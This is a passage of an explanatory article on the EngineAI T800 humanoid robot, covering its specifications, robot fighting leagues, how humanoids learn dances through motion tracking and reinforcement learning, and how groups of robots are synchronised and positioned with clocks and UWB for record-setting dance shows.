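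Exports are equally unclear. Gasgoo's *First batch of "Henan-made" humanoid robots, officially rolls off the line* (2026) lists North America as a destination for robots from Zhengzhou. Kalil writes in *Is EngineAI China's Next Humanoid Robotics Giant?* that EngineAI, unlike Unitree and AgiBot, missed the cut-off for approval to sell in the United States. Kalil expects its robots to stay scarce there.

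### Height, weight and joints

The usual figure of 75 kilograms is the lower end of EngineAI's own range, which goes up to 85 depending on the edition. The listed height of 173 centimetres is a little uncertain too. It is slightly below the one reported for the prototype, and Kalil has heard that production units are closer to 6 feet, or 183 centimetres. (He converts this to 1.5 metres, which must be a slip.)

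Each leg has six joints, the minimum needed to place a foot at any point within reach and at any angle, because position and orientation each take three numbers to specify. The cheaper editions have five joints per arm, so their hands can reach many places but not at every angle. The Pro and the Max have seven per arm, one more than the minimum, which lets the elbow move while the hand stays still.

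The waist probably matters more for dancing. Three of the editions have a single waist joint, so the trunk can turn about only one axis. The Max has three waist joints and can twist, bend and lean. No report says which edition danced in Longgang.

### What 450 newton metres means

The number that reporters quote most often is the maximum joint torque of 450 newton metres. Torque is turning force, and its effect depends on the length of the lever. At the end of a lever 0.4 metres long, a little shorter than the T800's lower leg, 450 newton metres push with

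450 / 0.4 ≈ 1,100 newtons,

which is the weight of about 115 kilograms.

The robot needs much of this torque just to hold itself up. If a 75-kilogram T800 stands on one bent leg with its weight acting 0.3 metres behind the knee, the knee has to supply 75 × 9.8 × 0.3, or about 220 newton metres, to keep the robot from sinking. That leaves about the same amount for jumping or landing.

This is a peak value, which a joint can reach only briefly. An electric motor's torque is proportional to the current, but the heat produced in its windings rises with the square of the current. A joint producing three times its sustainable torque therefore generates heat nine times as fast, and the controller has to cut the current before the windings burn. EngineAI cools the leg joints with air, which raises the sustainable torque, but the sheet does not list that value. According to a footnote, the listed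 figures vary with the task and the robot's posture.

The battery also limits how long the T800 can run at peak power. EngineAI advertises a peak of 14,000 watts, and the sheet lists a running time of three to five hours. Running at that peak for four hours would take 56 kilowatt-hours, about the capacity of a mid-sized electric car's battery, and a battery that size would weigh well over 200 kilograms. The T800 weighs 75 kilograms with its battery, according to New Atlas. The robot can kick hard and may run for four hours, but it must spend nearly all of that time at a small fraction of its peak power.

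The T800's torque and number of joints are not enough to show that it can move as well as a human athlete, or better, although New Atlas took them as signs that it could. Strong joints make a jump possible, but landing it depends on the controller. The hands can hold only 5 kilograms, however strong the legs are. EngineAI has pitched the T800 as stronger than most adult workers, with more endurance, at about a third of the cost, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *EngineAI taking orders for ‘worker robot’*. EngineAI's product page lists warehouse work as the first application, but a robot that can lift only 5 kilograms would be of limited use there.

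### Was the launch video computer-generated?

On 3 December 2025 EngineAI released a video in which a T800 smashed through doors, punched, and performed spinning and jumping kicks. The video carried the notice "no speed up, no AIGC, no CGI" (AIGC means AI-generated content). Many viewers thought the robot moved too fast and fluidly to be real, and The Express Tribune's *Chinese firm shares video to counter claims* reports that the dim studio lighting added to the doubts.

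According to Thu Thao (2025), in *Chinese humanoid robot’s martial-arts demo sparks skepticism*, the company responded the next day with behind-the-scenes footage of similar moves. It then released a clip, filmed from several angles, of a T800 kicking Zhao. Sharma quotes him joking afterwards that he could not guarantee he would survive the next test. BGR's *Humanoid Robot Showed Off Its Fighting Abilities By Kicking The Company's CEO* still described viewers as sceptical.

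All of this footage came from EngineAI, so in December 2025 skeptics had no strong reason to change their minds. Stronger evidence came in 2026, when T800s threw punches and high kicks in front of paying crowds while other people filmed. These performances make it unlikely that the moves in the launch video were computer graphics. The video may still flatter the robot, because EngineAI could have filmed many attempts and published only the best one, and viewers can't tell how many failed.

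### The fights

T800s stood on display in EngineAI's Shenzhen shop by January 2026, and one appeared on 9 February at the launch of the company's league, the Ultimate Robot Knock-out Legend, as Yicai Global's *World's First Commercial Humanoid Robot Fighting League Launches in China* reports. All teams use the same model, so they compete on software and armour. More than 200 teams applied and 32 qualified, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *World's first humanoid combat league held in Shenzhen* (2026).

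In the first bout, held in Shenzhen on 16 July, a robot called White Eagle kicked its opponent, Matador, in the head. Zhang (2026), relying on the organisers' account, writes in *Robots battle with punches, high kicks and even fight on* that the head came off. Common Dreams' *Amid Fears of Killer Robots, Humanoid MMA Fight in China* (2026) quotes a description of the head "hanging loose". Matador kept fighting and won by three rounds to two, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot fighting leagues, explained*.

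The organisers presented this as proof of toughness, and it is fair evidence of that. The T800's camera is in its head, so the robot can evidently stay upright without it, presumably by using motion sensors in the trunk and joints. But without the camera, it should have trouble finding its opponent. Matador was either punching more or less blindly, using another sensor that still worked, or getting help from a person.

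Falls are normal in these fights, and the league's rulebook gives a fallen robot 30 seconds to get up. Zhang repeats EngineAI's claim that the T800 recovers quickly after a knockdown, but Zhao has said that operators take over when a robot cannot get up by itself, so recovery sometimes fails. A count of falls, failed recoveries and broken joints would be the most useful result of what Yangcheng Evening News calls an extreme stress test, but nobody has published one.

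### Who is steering?

People controlled the ten T800s throughout a show in Riyadh on 9 September. In San Francisco the same month, an operator used a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers to steer a T800 against a human boxer, while the robot kept its own balance. At an October fight night in Singapore that used both G1s and T800s, the robots copied the movements of pilots in motion-capture suits.

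Xinhua's *Humanoid robots battle it out in Shanghai* (2026) says AI alone controlled every move in the fights held by EngineAI's league in Shanghai on 19 September. Zhao says only that most of the company's fights are autonomous, and that operators step in if a robot can't stand up or if its vision locks onto the wrong target, such as a camera operator. The league's rules permit both remote control and autonomy. Roboxing, a site that tracks the sport, says no league has yet shown a fully autonomous fight under match conditions.

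Zhao's version is believable, partly because it includes an embarrassing detail that a publicist would have left out, but it is still only the company's word. Video from the stands cannot show whether a robot picks its own punches or someone picks them with a gamepad, since the two look much the same. Ubergizmo's *That Terminator Fight Looks Real, But Autonomy Is The Real Question* (2026) similarly concludes that the encounter in a viral clip of a person facing a tall humanoid looks real, but that this does not mean the robot is autonomous.

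### Traffic duty and other jobs

Коммерсантъ includes "intelligent traffic management" in its list of uses for the T800, and Zeng and colleagues also mention traffic, along with retail and education. These are uses the company has in mind, and neither source names a junction where a T800 directs cars or a shop where one serves customers. EngineAI's product page adds hotels and warehouses, with a footnote that some of the features on the page are still in development. On 30 November, two weeks after the dance, EngineAI announced a package for inspection work in its release on its first developer conference, so the company was still launching its industrial products when the T800 was already well known as a fighter.

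No independent hands-on test seems to have measured the T800's torque, running time or carrying capacity. The fights come closest to a test of endurance. Five rounds of five minutes put the joints under heavy load, but 25 minutes of fighting, with breaks, is little evidence of how the robot would hold up over a four-hour shift.

### Twenty at once

Before November, the public had mostly seen T800s one or two at a time. The Shanghai event ended with three in the cage, two of them against Matador. In July, a Shenzhen shopping mall hosted exhibition bouts, robot parades and street dancing to promote the league, according to Shenzhen Government Online's *Humanoid robot fighting league debuts in Shenzhen* (2026). The item does not identify which robots danced or how many.

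The Longgang dance, which Antipov counts as the first public show of T800s under group control, was therefore new mainly in scale. It used twenty T800s, which together weigh at least 1.5 tonnes, and each had to keep its place in the rows without knocking over a neighbour. The developers claim they can coordinate more than a hundred.

The dance also gave a first hint of how reliable the T800 is, because 20 of them had to work at once in front of an adjudicator. A single fighting robot can have its own team of engineers and a spare backstage. But 20 is a small sample, and no one has independently confirmed that every T800 that started also finished. Even if they all did, robots that each had a 14% chance of failing per performance would still produce a flawless run about one time in twenty.

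## How one humanoid robot learns a dance

A humanoid robot has to keep its balance while it dances, so it can't simply replay stored joint angles as the toy robots of 2016 to 2018 did. If the floor is a little more slippery than the choreographer assumed, or a motor a little weaker, the robot starts to tip, and replaying the stored angles won't restore its balance.

A humanoid robot usually learns a dance through motion tracking, in which a controller makes the robot follow a prepared sequence of poses while keeping its balance. Engineers record a human dancer, fit the movement to the robot's body and train the controller by trial and error in simulation. The trained controller, called a policy, is a neural network that turns sensor readings into commands for the joints. During training, engineers vary the simulated physics so that the controller can cope with real floors and motors. They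 then copy it to the robot.

None of the news reports on the Longgang dance explains how the robots' makers trained its routines. They probably used some version of this method, because most recent research on dancing humanoids does and much of the software is open source. But *Dynamic Whole-Body Dancing with Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a four-minute live performance by a full-size humanoid, the Kuavo 4Pro, that didn't use a trained policy. The robot's controller used a physical model of the robot to predict the next moments of the dance, and moved the next foothold when necessary to keep the robot upright.

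### From the dancer to the robot

Motion capture turns a person's movement into numbers. It traditionally requires a sensor suit or a studio full of cameras, but an ordinary video can now be enough. Shehata (2026), in *From Festival Video to the Stage*, taught a Unitree G1 the Awa Odori, a festival dance from Tokushima in Japan, using a public instructional video of a professional dancer. Software estimated the dancer's pose in each of 1,032 frames (43 seconds of video). The software failed on a clip of the men's version, in which parts of the body were hidden from the single camera.

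Software that estimates poses from video produces some that no body could hold. *KungfuBot* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2025) filters these out by measuring the distance on the ground between the point directly below the body's centre of mass and the centre of pressure, where the push of the floor acts on the feet. If the points are too far apart for too many frames in a row, the filter rejects the sequence. It rejected four of ten test sequences. When the team trained policies on all ten, none of the policies for the rejected four got further than 54% of the way through on average, while those for the accepted six ran nearly to the end.

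The next step is to fit the movement to the robot, whose limbs differ in length from a person's and whose joints bend in fewer directions. Fitting software searches for joint angles that put the robot's hands and feet in the corresponding places without exceeding any joint's limits. Shehata's result was a table with one row per frame and 36 columns: three for the position of the robot's body, four for its orientation and 29 for the joint angles. Software then converted the table to 50 rows a second, the rate at which the policy sends commands.

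At this stage the dance looks right on a screen, but the fitting takes no account of balance.

A dance has to be fitted to each robot model separately. *Fast Motion Retargeting Pipeline for Scalable Humanoid Robot Learning* (2026) shows the same human movements on 12 different humanoids. The T800, G1 and X2 in Longgang differ in size and build, so even if every group had danced the same choreography, the makers would have had to fit it to each model, and would normally have needed a separate policy for each too. *MimicAll* (2026) aims to remove the need for separate policies with one that works across bodies, and tests it on 464 simulated bodies from 21 families of humanoid.

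### Scoring the imitation

The policy learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score for each attempt. The score has to reward a robot for staying close to the dancer's poses. A common form is

*r* = exp(−‖*p* − *p̂*‖² / *σ*²).

Here *p* is the robot's pose, for example the positions of its body parts, and *p̂* is the target pose at the same moment of the dance. The double bars stand for the distance between the two, averaged over the body parts, and exp is the exponential function. The score is 1 for a perfect match and falls toward 0 as the error grows, at a rate set by the tolerance *σ*.

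Shehata set *σ* to 0.3 metres for the positions of the body parts. If they are 10 centimetres off, the score is

exp(−0.1² / 0.3²) = exp(−0.11) ≈ 0.89.

An error of 30 centimetres scores 0.37, and one of 60 centimetres scores 0.02. In simulation, the policy for Shehata's longest performance averaged 0.96 on this part of the score, which corresponds to an error of about 6 centimetres.

If the tolerance *σ* were several metres, sloppy and precise dancing would get almost the same score. If it were 5 centimetres, an early attempt that was 30 centimetres off would score practically zero, and so would a slightly better one at 20 centimetres, so the score would barely change as the robot improved. Xie and colleagues solve this by starting with a large tolerance and reducing it as the average error falls. In their tests, fixed tolerances worked well for some movements and badly for others, while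 the adjustable one came close to the best result on all of them.

This way of scoring comes from computer animation. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) used it to teach simulated characters to walk, dance and do backflips. Its score was a weighted sum of four such exponentials, with 65% of the weight on the joint angles and the rest on joint speeds, the positions of the hands and feet, and the centre of mass. Robot versions add penalties for things that do no harm in animation, such as jerky commands or joints pressed against their stops.

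### From angles to turning force

The policy doesn't set the motor torque directly. It sends a target angle for each joint, and a much simpler controller turns the target into torque:

torque = *k*ₚ · (target angle − angle) − *k*_d · (angular speed).

The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards the target, and the stiffness *k*ₚ sets how hard it pulls. The second term acts like a shock absorber. It resists motion in either direction, more strongly the faster the joint turns, and *k*_d sets how strong that resistance is.

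In Shehata's dance policy, *k*ₚ is about 99 newton metres per radian for the stiffest leg joints. (A radian is about 57 degrees.) Shehata trained it with the method that Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025) describe in *BeyondMimic*, which derives both numbers from the inertia of the motor and a chosen natural frequency of 10 hertz. By their formulas, *k*_d is then about 6.3 newton metre seconds per radian. Suppose the target is 0.2 radians, or 11 degrees, ahead of the joint, and the joint is already turning towards it at 1 radian per second. The torque is

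99 × 0.2 − 6.3 × 1 ≈ 13.5 newton metres.

These springs are soft, so a joint under load can settle far from its target. If a 35-kilogram G1 stands on one bent leg with its weight acting 15 centimetres behind the knee, the knee has to supply about 35 × 9.8 × 0.15 = 51 newton metres. A motionless joint with a stiffness of 99 produces that torque only if the target is about 0.52 radians from the actual angle. The policy therefore has to command a knee about 30 degrees straighter than the angle the robot has to hold. Liao and colleagues accordingly treat the targets as a way of producing torque and do not expect the joints to reach them.

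Stiffer springs would follow the targets more closely but also amplify sensor noise and make each footstep land harder. The walking controller that Shehata ran on the same G1 uses a stiffness of up to 300 in the legs.

### A year of practice in a few nights

An untrained policy sends nearly random commands, and the simulated robot falls over at once. The training algorithm tries many small variations of the commands, compares their scores with the predicted scores, and changes the network so that the better variations become more likely. It limits how far the network can change in each round, because a big change based on a few lucky attempts could ruin what already works.

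This takes far more falls than a real robot would survive, so Shehata ran 2,048 simulated G1s at once on one consumer graphics card. Together they took at least 40,000 control steps a second, or more than 13 minutes of dancing for every second of computing. The first 30,000 rounds of training add up to about 340 days of practice. The score reached half its final value after 856 rounds and 90% after 4,960.

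Peng and colleagues found that two details of practice were critical for difficult moves. The first is starting each attempt at a random point in the movement. A character that always starts a backflip from the beginning will crash every time until it can land, so jumping only lowers its score, and it learns to stay on the ground. If some attempts start in mid-air, it can practise the landing first. The second is ending an attempt as soon as the character falls. Otherwise it would spend much of its early practice struggling on the floor.

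In a long dance, a few seconds may be much harder than the rest, so Liao and colleagues divide the recording into one-second pieces and start more attempts shortly before the places where the robot tends to fail. With this method, 8,000 rounds of training were enough for a dance recording of about three minutes, whereas without it the policy still failed at a cartwheel after 30,000 rounds.

### Varying the simulated physics

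No simulation matches a real robot exactly. Gears have friction, cables add weight, and the sensor in each joint may be a degree off. A policy that has practised on a single simulated robot may depend on details that the real one doesn't share. Engineers therefore change the physics between attempts, which they call domain randomisation. Shehata used these ranges for the long performances:

| Quantity | Range in training |
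|---|---|
| Friction between foot and floor | 0.3 to 1.2 |
| Mass of each body part | 85% to 115% of the nominal value |
| Centre of mass of the body | up to 8 cm off in each direction |
| Stiffness and damping of the joints | 80% to 120% |
| Zero point of each joint | up to 0.02 radians (about 1 degree) off |
| Sudden pushes | every 3 to 6 seconds |

This also helps with a group dance, because two robots of the same model differ slightly in mass, motors and calibration, and a policy that copes with the whole range should run on either of them. The makers in Longgang would not have needed to train a separate policy for each of 20 T800s.

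More variation can make a policy worse. Shehata discarded one version for this reason after widening the range for the joints to 0.05 radians and shifting the centre of mass further. A robot trained to handle a wide range of conditions tends to move cautiously, which is bad for dancing. Liao and colleagues vary only the friction, the zero points of the joints and the centre of mass, and add pushes.

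The alternative is to make the simulation more accurate. In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran ordinary policies on a real G1 and recorded the commands and the robot's movements. When they replayed the commands in the simulator, the simulated robot moved differently. They trained a second network to adjust the commands until the simulated movements matched the real ones, then retrained the original policy in the corrected simulator. On the real robot, the average error in a kick fell from 61 to 50 millimetres. In a basketball player's celebration that was not used to make the correction, it fell from 159 to 112 millimetres.

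The improvement is real, but collecting the data overheated the robots' motors and broke two G1s. The team ran five movements 30 times each. Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recordings, so they settled for 100 and corrected only the ankles. A company with many robots of its own could do this more easily than a university.

### What happened on a real floor

Shehata's paper is unusually useful because it lists the failures along the way. The first version completed 98.3% of its ten-second attempts in simulation. At that rate, it would have finished the 43-second routine on a real robot about 93% of the time. But in at least three runs on the real G1, it fell every time, after about ten seconds.

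The second version got through the dance twice, but only on a foam mat with a person's hand steadying it. This was partly because the robot estimates its position on the floor from its own movements, and the estimate drifts. If the policy relies on a wrong estimate, the robot steps sideways to correct an error that doesn't exist. Shehata added false position readings to the training so that the policy would rely on them less, and the next version danced for 22 seconds on a hard floor without help. There were very few runs, but the improvement was obvious.

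The biggest improvement came from changing the dance. Shehata reduced the leg movements to at most half of the dancer's, kept the robot roughly in place, and left the arm movements unchanged, since they give the Awa Odori its character. The robot finished this version in all three attempts, but then fell because the recording stopped abruptly and the walking controller took over while the robot was still moving. Adding an ending in which the robot comes to rest in its opening stance solved this.

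A 43-second dance would have been too short for Longgang, where each group had to dance for at least a minute. Shehata made a longer routine by joining repeated sections of the recording, and the G1 danced it for 9.7 minutes without a safety rope. The robot occasionally lost its balance but recovered each time, and it finished about 1.5 metres behind its starting point. That is only about 15 centimetres a minute, but robots dancing in rows could drift into each other. Shehata had trained this policy without the false position readings, which may be why the robot drifted.

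One remaining problem for anyone who puts on a show is that robots running these policies consistently fall on foam. *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026) reports that a G1 on a soft mattress could squat with both feet down but would have needed special training to walk stably. These policies are therefore much better suited to a hard, level street than to a padded stage.

The other problem is a software fault. The policy file also stores the stiffness and damping of the joints, and Shehata's tools sometimes saved wrong values, apparently because the random variations from training ended up in the file. The robot then trembled, veered off and fell, with no error message. If somebody copied such a file to a whole group of robots, they could all fail in the same performance.

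Getting on and off the stage is also difficult, because the G1's built-in walking software lets another program take over only after the robot has gone limp. Shehata shortened the limp period to between 45 and 141 milliseconds, during which the knees sagged by 3 to 5 degrees. One earlier attempt at the handover ended in a slow collapse, and another ended in an emergency stop.

### Success rates and errors

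Research since 2025 shows that a real humanoid can do this repeatedly, though few papers report enough runs to measure precisely how reliably.

Liao and colleagues trained policies on 25 recordings of about three minutes each, and all of them ran to the end in simulation. They then chose 29 demanding clips for a real G1, including the Charleston, the moonwalk and two consecutive cartwheels. The robot repeated some short moves five times in a row. The researchers give no error figures from the real robot, but they report that it occasionally failed when it lost track of its own position.

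Xie and colleagues measured ten runs of a Tai Chi sequence on a G1. The average error was 36.6 millimetres, close to the 33.2 millimetres in simulation. But Tai Chi is slow, and the figure doesn't include errors in where the robot stood in the room. In simulation, their error rose from 28 millimetres for easy movements to 125 for hard ones. *KungfuBot*'s project page lists 15 movements the team ran on the real robot, including one dance.

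The largest of the hardware tests is in *Bionic Human-Motion Style Transfer for Physically Executable Whole-Body Control of Humanoid Robots* (2026), whose method makes movements more expressive by an adjustable amount. A G1 completed 120 of 125 runs, and most of the failures happened at the stronger settings, where the upper body swayed more. Shehata faced the same trade-off and gave up leg movement for stability. In *Learning Asynchronous Upper-body Task-space Trajectory Tracking Policy for Humanoid Robots* (2026), a G1 completed 60 of 70 runs of everyday movements, such as kneeling and bending, without falling.

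Other systems start from a written request. *TEXEDO* (2026) turns descriptions such as "the man is doing salsa dance" into movements, and a G1 completed all 30 movements tested. *ECHO* (2026) reports success in all 80 runs, 20 for each command. The commands include waving, kicking, and walking followed by a squat, all of which are shorter and simpler than a stage routine.

| Work | Robot | Motions | Result | Runs on hardware |
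|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | simulated humanoid | 24 skills, including two dances of 1.6 and 2.5 seconds | dances scored 0.86 and 0.82 out of 1 | none |
| Gao and colleagues | G1 | kicks, jumps, balancing, celebrations | error of 50 mm (kick) and 112 mm (celebration) | 30 for each of five movements, to collect data |
| Xie and colleagues | G1 | martial arts, Tai Chi, dance | error of 36.6 mm (Tai Chi) | 10 measured |
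| Liao and colleagues | G1 | 29 clips, including dances | no success rate or error given | up to five repeats in a row |
| *Bionic Human-Motion Style Transfer for Physically Executable Whole-Body Control of Humanoid Robots* | G1 | movements in different styles | 96% completed | 125 |
| *Learning Asynchronous Upper-body Task-space Trajectory Tracking Policy for Humanoid Robots* | G1 | 14 everyday movements | 86% completed | 70 |
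| *TEXEDO* | G1 | 30 movements from text, including salsa | all completed, salsa error of 39 mm | 30 |
| Shehata | G1 | Awa Odori, 43 seconds | all completed | 3 |

The errors are not directly comparable because Gao and colleagues include the robot's position in the room, which makes their figures larger, while Xie and colleagues leave it out. A robot could also dance badly in a simulated run that counts as successful. *MimicAll* fails a run only if the body stays at least 0.8 metres or 1.6 radians away from its target for a tenth of a second.

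Three successes out of three are also weak evidence of reliability. A policy that failed 60% of the time would still succeed in all three runs about one time in 16. The 125 runs are better evidence, and 4% of them failed. If 20 robots each failed at that rate, all of them would finish in only 44% of performances. So either the dancers in Longgang were more reliable than this, or their routine was easier, or some of them fell.

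Almost all of this evidence comes from the G1, which is small enough for researchers to pick up when it falls. No study here tested the T800, which weighs about twice as much. The method should work on the T800 too, though the success rates may differ. The simulator can model any robot, and a full-size humanoid, the Kuavo 4Pro, has already danced on stage.

### Balancing and choosing

Someone sets the steps of such a dance before training starts. Peng and colleagues give the policy a number that rises steadily from 0 at the start of the movement to 1 at the end. Xie and colleagues use the same kind of number on a real robot. Their policy's only other inputs are recent joint angles and speeds, the tilt and rotation of the body, and its own last commands. It gets no input from a camera or microphone, so the robot would keep dancing if the music stopped and would walk into a chair placed in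 its way. Xie and colleagues list this lack of awareness among the limitations of their method.

The recording doesn't include how hard to drive each joint, so the policy learns the effort needed at each moment to keep the robot upright and close to the prepared pose. It can depart from the pose to keep the robot balanced, for example by bending a knee further or putting a foot down early. A G1 gets new commands every 20 milliseconds. In the stick model of a falling robot, with the centre of mass at 0.7 metres, a lean that starts from rest grows by only about 0.3% in that time.

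But the policy never changes which step comes next. In Shehata's words, the reference motion is "baked into the trained policy". A choreographer who wants a different arm movement has to edit the table of poses and train again, which took Shehata about two hours per change.

Newer systems separate balancing from choreography. The policy in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* follows many different sequences on a G1, including dances, and can switch between them without a restart. The researchers pushed and dragged the robot while it moved, and it kept or recovered its balance. *LIMMT* (2026) gets a similar policy from a tenth of the training data by selecting physically plausible and varied movements. With a policy like this, a company could load a new dance without training the policy again, though the steps would still have to come from outside it.

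In *TEXEDO* and *ECHO*, a program generates the movement, so the robot doesn't need a human dancer to copy for each new routine. A person still requests the type of dance, such as a salsa, and the balancing policy carries out whatever sequence it receives.

A robot comes closer to choosing its steps when it has to respond to somebody. *CoDance* (2026) trains a G1 to follow a human partner, even while the two hold hands. Cameras around the room track the person's pelvis and knees, and the robot adjusts its steps in response. Nobody can fix those steps in advance, because they depend on where the partner goes. But the robot is still following a lead, and it needs a room with a tracking system.

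Nothing in the reports from Longgang suggests that the robots did anything of this kind, and it would have made the record harder to set. Robots that run a fixed sequence on a fixed clock will reach each pose at nearly the same moment if they start together and their clocks agree.

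## How a group of robots is kept in time and in formation

Unlike a single robot, robots dancing in a group have to reach each pose at the same moment and stay in their places on the floor. Timing is the easier problem, because each robot can store the whole routine and needs only a shared start time. Small stepping errors add up, however, and joint sensors alone cannot measure how far a robot has drifted from its place.

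### Keeping time

If each robot stores the routine beforehand, the radio only has to carry a start signal and occasional corrections. A central computer could in theory send every movement by radio during the dance. For 110 robots with 29 joints each, 50 updates a second and 4 bytes per joint, that would take only about 5 megabits a second. But every robot would need 50 messages a second to arrive on time, and a link that lost 1% of them would lose 55 a second across the group.

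If the computer sends "start now", each robot starts when the message arrives, and delivery over a busy wireless network may take 5 milliseconds for one robot and 50 for another. It is better to send "start at 14:30:00" well in advance and let each robot wait for that time, though this works only if the robots' clocks agree.

To compare clocks, the computer sends a message at time *t*₁ on its own clock. The robot receives it at *t*₂ and replies at *t*₃, both on the robot's clock, and the reply reaches the computer at *t*₄. The robot's clock is then ahead by about

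[(*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₄)] / 2.

The formula assumes that messages take equally long in both directions. Suppose the robot's clock is 50 milliseconds ahead, the message takes 4 milliseconds to arrive, the robot replies 1 millisecond later, and the reply takes 10 milliseconds. The four recorded times are 0, 54, 55 and 15, and the formula gives 47 milliseconds instead of 50. The error of 3 milliseconds is half the difference between the two delays. Software can reduce it by repeating the exchange and keeping only the fastest replies.

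After that, the clocks drift apart slowly. If two clocks differ in speed by 20 parts per million, then over the 343 seconds of the Jinan dance they drift apart by

343 × 0.00002 ≈ 0.007 seconds,

or 7 milliseconds. In music with 120 beats a minute, a beat lasts 500 milliseconds, so no spectator would notice. Over a full hour the difference would be 72 milliseconds, which might begin to show, but the groups in Longgang could have set their clocks again before each turn. The music player has a clock too, and the robots have to agree with it as well as with one another.

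"Millisecond synchronisation" is easy to believe of the robots' clocks but much harder to believe of their hands and feet. A G1's policy sends new commands every 20 milliseconds, so two robots with perfect clocks can still be up to 20 milliseconds apart unless they also line up these cycles. Their arms and legs also lag behind their target positions. Xie and colleagues measured an average error of about 37 millimetres in Tai Chi. A hand that moves at 1 metre per second and trails its target by that distance is 37 milliseconds late. Robots of the same model with the same policy tend to be late by similar amounts, which hides much of the lag from the audience.

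A show doesn't need such precision. 颜 reported a timing error of less than 0.1 seconds for the dance outside the robot shop in June. That could be as much as a fifth of a beat, but the dance still impressed the guests.

A shared clock also lets robots do different things at the same time. Four LUS2 robots from a Shenzhen company were runners-up in group dance at the 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games. According to 环球网, each robot had its own movements, but the four parts fitted together.

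### How small steps add up

If each step puts a robot 1 centimetre off in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and after *n* steps the robot is typically √*n* centimetres from its place. With one step per beat, it takes 686 steps in 343 seconds and ends up about 26 centimetres off. Errors that always point the same way don't cancel, so a bias of only 1 millimetre per step adds up to 69 centimetres over the same 686 steps.

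Shehata's G1 drifted about 15 centimetres a minute, or almost 90 centimetres over a dance as long as the one in Jinan. Drift causes collisions when it differs between robots. If every robot drifted the same way, the formation would stay intact and the only problem would be the edge of the stage. Small errors in direction also matter, since a robot that walks 3 metres while facing 2 degrees off course ends up 10 centimetres to the side.

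A robot's motion sensors are a poor remedy. They measure acceleration, and software has to add it up twice to get a position. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, becomes

½ × 0.01 × 60² = 18 metres

after a minute. Working out each step from the joint angles is far more accurate, but it misses a foot that slips. The robot needs something outside its body to measure against.

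### UWB positioning

Ultra-wideband (UWB) positioning uses radio beacons, called anchors, at known places around the stage. In its basic form, the robot sends a short pulse, an anchor answers, and the robot measures the time until the answer arrives. The distance is

*d* = *c* · (*T*_round − *T*_reply) / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light, *T*_round the total time and *T*_reply the time the anchor took to answer. Distances to three anchors are enough to locate a robot on a flat floor, unless the anchors are in a straight line. Extra anchors help when something blocks one of them.

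Radio signals travel about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an accuracy of 10 centimetres requires timing them to about a third of a nanosecond. This requires very short pulses, which spread over a wide band of radio frequencies, hence the name ultra-wideband.

Clock drift hardly affects the dance, but it would cause large errors in this distance measurement. If an anchor takes 300 microseconds to answer and its clock differs from the robot's by 20 parts per million, the reply time is wrong by 6 nanoseconds and the distance by 90 centimetres. Many systems therefore exchange a third message to cancel nearly all of this error.

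Large groups also run short of radio time. If 110 robots each measured the distance to four anchors ten times a second, and each exchange took a millisecond, they would need 4.4 seconds of radio time every second. The anchors can instead transmit on a common clock while the robots only listen and compare arrival times, which allows any number of robots to use the same signals.

UWB readings jump about by several centimetres, but these errors don't build up. The robot's own estimate of its steps is smooth but drifts. Software can combine the two by following the step estimate from moment to moment and pulling it gently towards the UWB position. At 15 centimetres a minute, a robot drifts a quarter of a centimetre in a second. If it takes ten UWB readings in that second, each about 10 centimetres off at random, their average is about 3 centimetres off.

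Averaging doesn't help when a person or another robot stands between the robot and an anchor, because the pulse may then arrive by a longer, reflected path, making every reading too long. Gentle correction limits the effect of a false reading, which could otherwise make a robot step sideways for no reason, as Shehata's G1 once did.

### Who goes where

Formation control requires knowing where each robot is and deciding where it should be. In the simplest version, a computer gives every robot a slot, a fixed offset from the centre of the formation. When the formation moves or turns, the slots move with it. Turns are hardest for the robots at the edge because they have to walk the farthest. In a quarter turn, a robot 10 metres from the centre has to walk almost 16 metres.

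To change the formation, the computer has to assign each robot a new slot. If the straight paths of two robots cross, swapping their destinations shortens the total distance, so the assignment with the shortest total distance has no crossing paths. Two robots can still come too close where their paths run near each other, and the computer has to check for that separately. Swapping also requires that either robot can do the other's part, which is a practical reason to use identical robots with identical software.

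### 110 robots in Jinan

The Jinan performance, which holds the simultaneous title, is much better documented than the one in Shenzhen. On 24 October 2026, 110 of AgiBot's A3 humanoids danced for 5 minutes 43 seconds at the Yellow River International Convention and Exhibition Center. According to an AgiBot press release, the A3 is as tall as the T800 but weighs only 55 kilograms, so the 110 robots weighed about 6 tonnes in total.

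The fullest description is in *110台人形机器人同台起舞，智元远征A3创吉尼斯世界纪录* (2026) by 浦东观察, a news account that presents AgiBot as a representative company of Pudong, a district of Shanghai. The robots walked to new positions, jumped, changed formation, moved in waves and formed the numbers of a countdown. The article also uses the word 翻转, which can mean a flip or a turn. Global Times writes "flips", while Antipov writes of turns. Turns are more likely, because a hundred robots somersaulting together would probably have been the headline.

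AgiBot controlled the performance with LinkBots, its platform for controlling groups of robots. According to the company's account in 浦东观察, LinkBots gives the robots a common time base, plans their paths together and synchronises them to the millisecond. The A3 comes with ultra-wideband (UWB) positioning. Wang Chuang, a senior vice-president of AgiBot, said that the production line also gives every robot the same joint zero points, torque settings and library of movements. This uniformity would help, because robots with the same calibration make more similar errors.

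*AgiBot synchronise 110 humanoïdes Expedition A3 pour un record Guinness* (2026), Le Fil Robotique's AI-written summary of a Pandaily report, attributes to Wang the further details that LinkBots calculates paths from each robot's actual state rather than simply replaying recorded movements, that the UWB positions are accurate to within 10 centimetres, and that subgroups can receive separate commands. Calculating the paths this way is consistent with using the shared library if the dance steps came from the library and LinkBots adjusted only the paths across the floor. The waves and numbers would have required separate commands, since different robots have to do different things at the same moment.

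The reports differ on the radio links. Antipov mentions 5G and Wi-Fi. 闪电新闻, a news service in Shandong, where AgiBot had these robots made, describes a link with two 5G modules in *上百台人形机器人同时跳舞，刷新吉尼斯世界纪录！* (2026) and doesn't mention Wi-Fi. A second module helps if the first fails, but less so if both depend on the same base station.

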